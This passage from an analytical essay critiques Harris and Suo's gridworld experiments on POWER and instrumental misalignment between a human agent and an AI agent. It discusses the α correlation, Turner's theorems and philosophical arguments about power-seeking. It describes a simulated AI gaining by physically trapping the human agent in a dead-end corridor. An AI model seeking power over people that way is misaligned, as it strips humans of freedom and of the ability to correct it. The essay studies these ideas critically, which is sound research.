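Both agents in this version still value central cells most, which is instrumental convergence in the ordinary sense, but this causes no misalignment because they can occupy the centre together. So the negative α in Harris's shared-cell runs comes from how the rewards depend on joint states, since valuing the same cells can't produce it alone.

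Without blocking, α can be negative only if Agent H's preferred cell changes with Agent A's position. It isn't enough for Agent H's reward to depend on that position. Suppose Agent H's reward is one random number for its own cell plus another for Agent A's cell, and Agent A's reward has the same form. Agent H's best move never depends on Agent A. Agent A follows its own unrelated goals, so its movements add the same average amount to Agent H's reward wherever Agent A starts, and α is again 0.

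With Harris's rewards, that happens all the time. For very short-sighted agents who can share cells, one can predict the sign of α without running any experiments. As in the hand calculation, extra options for Agent A raise its own POWER and lower Agent H's (or leave it unchanged where Agent H has only one move). So α is negative on every map where some cells have more exits than others.

This argument works for any reward distribution with a finite average, not just the uniform one, provided that the draws for different joint states are independent. Harris and Suo suggest trying power-law rewards, but for agents like these that might change the size of α and couldn't change its sign. They also describe misalignment by default as "fairly robust", which is true here, but one assumption about rewards guarantees it.

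The assumption is more reasonable if a goal is a preference over whole states of the world. Harris took this view in *All of Edouard Harris's Comments + Replies*, when a reader, Alex Flint, asked how the measures would apply to a human and an AI building a house. Harris answered that the reward functions would assign a value to every possible arrangement of matter. Someone who wants a house may care where the digger is, but most people would be about equally happy with two arrangements that differ only in the position of a digger three streets away. Harris's model gives those two arrangements unrelated rewards. Real goals presumably lie between that extreme and the own-cell version.

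The no-overlap rule creates real scarcity, since only one agent can hold the best cell, but by itself this has little effect on α. If the agents cared only about their own cells, and the rule removed the maze's 31 shared-cell states without hindering either agent's movement, α would be −1/30, or about −0.03, compared with −0.45 in the published runs. Blocking between agents would change that figure, and a run with own-cell rewards would measure by how much. That run would also test the earlier explanation of the corridor, because Agent A would no longer have reason to keep Agent H in a particular place, except to keep it out of the way.

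### From opposed valuations to conflict

Two agents can value situations in opposite ways and still have no reason to act against each other. Agent A would have a reason to restrict Agent H only if Agent A did better when Agent H was badly placed. In the shared-cell runs, Agent A's POWER barely changes with Agent H's position, so it has little reason to restrict Agent H.

The incentive to confine the other agent belongs mostly to the human (Agent H), who has more POWER when the AI (Agent A) is in a corner. Agent H can't act on this incentive, because it settled its policy while Agent A was still moving at random.

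Anyone who reproduces the shared-cell runs can separate the two incentives, because the covariance behind α splits exactly into three parts:

Cov(POWER_H, POWER_A) = C_A + C_H + C_joint

C_A is calculated by averaging each agent's POWER over all of Agent H's positions, then taking the covariance of the two averages across Agent A's positions. C_H is the same calculation with the positions swapped, and C_joint is the rest of the total covariance. In the one-step calculation, C_A accounts for the entire covariance. A strongly negative C_H would be more worrying, because Agent A would do worse when Agent H is well placed and so would have a reason to interfere. Traps that depend on a particular combination of positions would contribute to C_joint.

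Harris also writes that instrumental misalignment is a sufficient but not a necessary condition for instrumental convergence. The Minecraft example shows why it isn't necessary, but "sufficient" looks too strong. In the four-state example worked out by hand, α was negative although neither agent wanted anything the other had.

Corridor blocking is better evidence of conflict, because there the AI does gain from the human's confinement. To measure how often the AI would block the corridor, one could count the goals for which Agent A's best policy is to close it and stay there. One could then compare that with how often Agent A would stand in the same cell if Agent H were somewhere else.

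### A human who never adapts

Agent H stops learning before Agent A starts, but this contributes almost nothing to H's loss of POWER when the agents are very short-sighted and can share cells. Averaged over all its possible goals, an optimising Agent A is equally likely to move to any cell within reach, just as it is under the random seed policy. Retraining Agent H on this average behaviour would therefore leave its policies unchanged.

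When the agents are far-sighted, however, a trained Agent A's average behaviour no longer looks random. An Agent H that had seen this behaviour might stay out of the dead-end corridor when Agent A was close, or leave before the exit closed. The objection is therefore most serious for the corridor result, which is otherwise the best evidence of conflict in the series.

One reader, Flint, questioned the same assumption by asking about chess and Go, where a player with pieces in the centre seems to have a kind of power even though each player's only goal is to win. Harris conceded that the definition is of little use for evenly matched opponents, since the only chess game that fits the model is one between a human and a superintelligent AI. But Harris suspected that if one player moved at random and the other had a reasonable range of goals about which pieces to hold, POWER would tend to be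 high in positions with many available moves.

In *All of Noosphere89's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous commenter Noosphere89 thought that AIs would probably learn vastly faster than humans in the long term, partly because people can't easily modify their brains, but might not in the short term. Harris agreed, and called the model useful "in the limit case, but not really so in the transient case". This narrows the claim considerably, because the experiments represent a world in which AI is already far ahead of people, not the period in which people could still notice what an AI was doing and respond.

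Flint also described two agents who want exactly the same house, but neither can tell what the other is thinking. Each might reason that its own survival makes the house safer, start gathering resources to protect itself, and end up fighting its ally. Harris replied that the model offers little insight into imperfect information.

Neither of them mentioned that α wouldn't reflect the fight even if the model included imperfect information, because α is always 1 when the agents' goals are identical. The damage would appear only as lower POWER for both agents.

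Agent H's frozen policy also rules out bargaining. The car buyer's public commitment works because the seller sees it and gives in, though Harris thought that whether to make one depends on the context. Agent H can't revise its policy in response to a threat, so in the maze Agent A can gain from physically trapping Agent H but not from threatening to.

### What a correlation leaves out

Harris writes that a coefficient like the reward correlation, β, "isn't a useful alignment metric for any real-world application". Even a high correlation can be misleading. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, which a human values at 1 to 100. An AI gives every outcome the same value as the human does, except that it swaps the best and the worst. The correlation between their values is still 0.88, but if the AI can bring about any outcome, it will choose the one that the human values at 1.

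None of the published runs tests a case like this, because Harris's mixing method never produces an AI whose goals are nearly right.

The POWER correlation, α, has a similar weakness because it counts every position pair equally. Well-trained agents would spend most of their time in a few joint states, and a severe conflict in those states could have little effect on α if hundreds of other states were harmless.

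As a correlation, α also doesn't measure how much POWER Agent H loses, which can be little when α is strongly negative and a lot when α is near zero. In the one-step calculation for the 3x3 grid, most of the POWER that Agent H loses in the centre is due to Agent A being on the grid at all, and α reflects only the smaller part that depends on where Agent A stands. It would help to report, alongside α, Agent H's average POWER with and without Agent A.

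### How the results relate to Turner's theorems

Harris took the definition of POWER from Turner and colleagues, but he acknowledges in a footnote that he had to loosen it to cover Agent H's imperfect policy. None of Turner's theorems implies the two-agent result.

The theorems come closest to applying to Agent A. Once Agent H's policy is frozen, Agent A faces a single-agent problem, so a theorem could help show which states give it more POWER if the environment had the right symmetry. But a frozen policy that moves Agent H towards particular cells will usually break that symmetry. Even where a theorem applied, it would not cover what happens to Agent H.

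Harris doesn't offer a general theorem for two agents. Harris and Suo call their findings "existence proofs" and say they are based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. They ran hundreds of experiments but had room to describe only a handful, and they don't report how many of the others gave a negative α or how they chose which ones to publish. They believe that misalignment by default is robust, but add that they could be wrong and that this would be good news. They are most interested in finding environments where the misalignment doesn't occur, since those might offer hints about how to prevent it.

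Turner's later warning against treating reward as an agent's goal matters mainly for what the calculations imply about AI systems trained in practice. Turner has described the study of optimal agents as a relaxed problem, a simplified version that researchers solve first to learn about the harder one. In the same exchange, Turner agreed with a critic that the goals an agent might learn are very different from the space of all reward functions, and said that one must consider how the training method shapes the final policy. Turner still thought that the idealised theory helped people reason about real systems. Harris's grids are idealised in the same way, with the further assumption that the human's goals are random too.

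### Two recent arguments about power-seeking

Philosophers have since questioned how much anyone can predict from the fact that power is useful. Their arguments concern power-seeking in general rather than Harris's experiments, but parts of them apply to interpreting a POWER map.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines three versions of instrumental convergence, from weaker to stronger. Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations the options are unranked, so knowing that agents tend to seek power doesn't help predict what an agent will do.

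POWER, by contrast, always produces a ranking because it gives every state a number, averaged over a chosen distribution of goals. For example, a short-sighted agent alone on the 3x3 grid has more POWER at the centre than at a corner, but it can't reach that corner from the centre in one step. With uniform rewards, the centre is the better starting point for half of all goals, the corner is better for one in six, and it makes no difference for the remaining third. Tarsney's result is therefore a reason not to use the map to predict where any particular agent will go, but it doesn't undermine the calculation of α, which needs only the averages.

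Tarsney also argues that convergence is more likely to predict behaviour when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Agent A has no such chance in most of the maze. It learns with full knowledge of the human's policy, but the grid limits its actions, and Harris and Suo found only one place, the corridor, where it could take away most of the human's freedom of movement.

The usual argument for AI risk is that people will be able to build powerful AI agents, that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), like Thorstad's earlier paper, challenges the use of instrumental convergence to support the last two claims.

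The paper separates two ideas that Nick Bostrom's statement of the thesis combines, which it calls goal realization and goal pursuit. Goal realization is the idea that having power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal. Goal pursuit is the idea that agents are therefore likely to seek power. Becoming prime minister would help most people get what they want, yet very few try, because the attempt would require large sacrifices and is unlikely to succeed.

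POWER falls on the goal-realization side of this distinction. The distinction matters less for Agent A than for a person, because Agent A always follows its best policy and so takes any route to power that gains it more than it gives up. But Harris's maps don't show what Agent A gives up along the way. Its POWER is high near the corridor entrance when Agent H is inside, but for many of its goals, walking there may still not be worthwhile.
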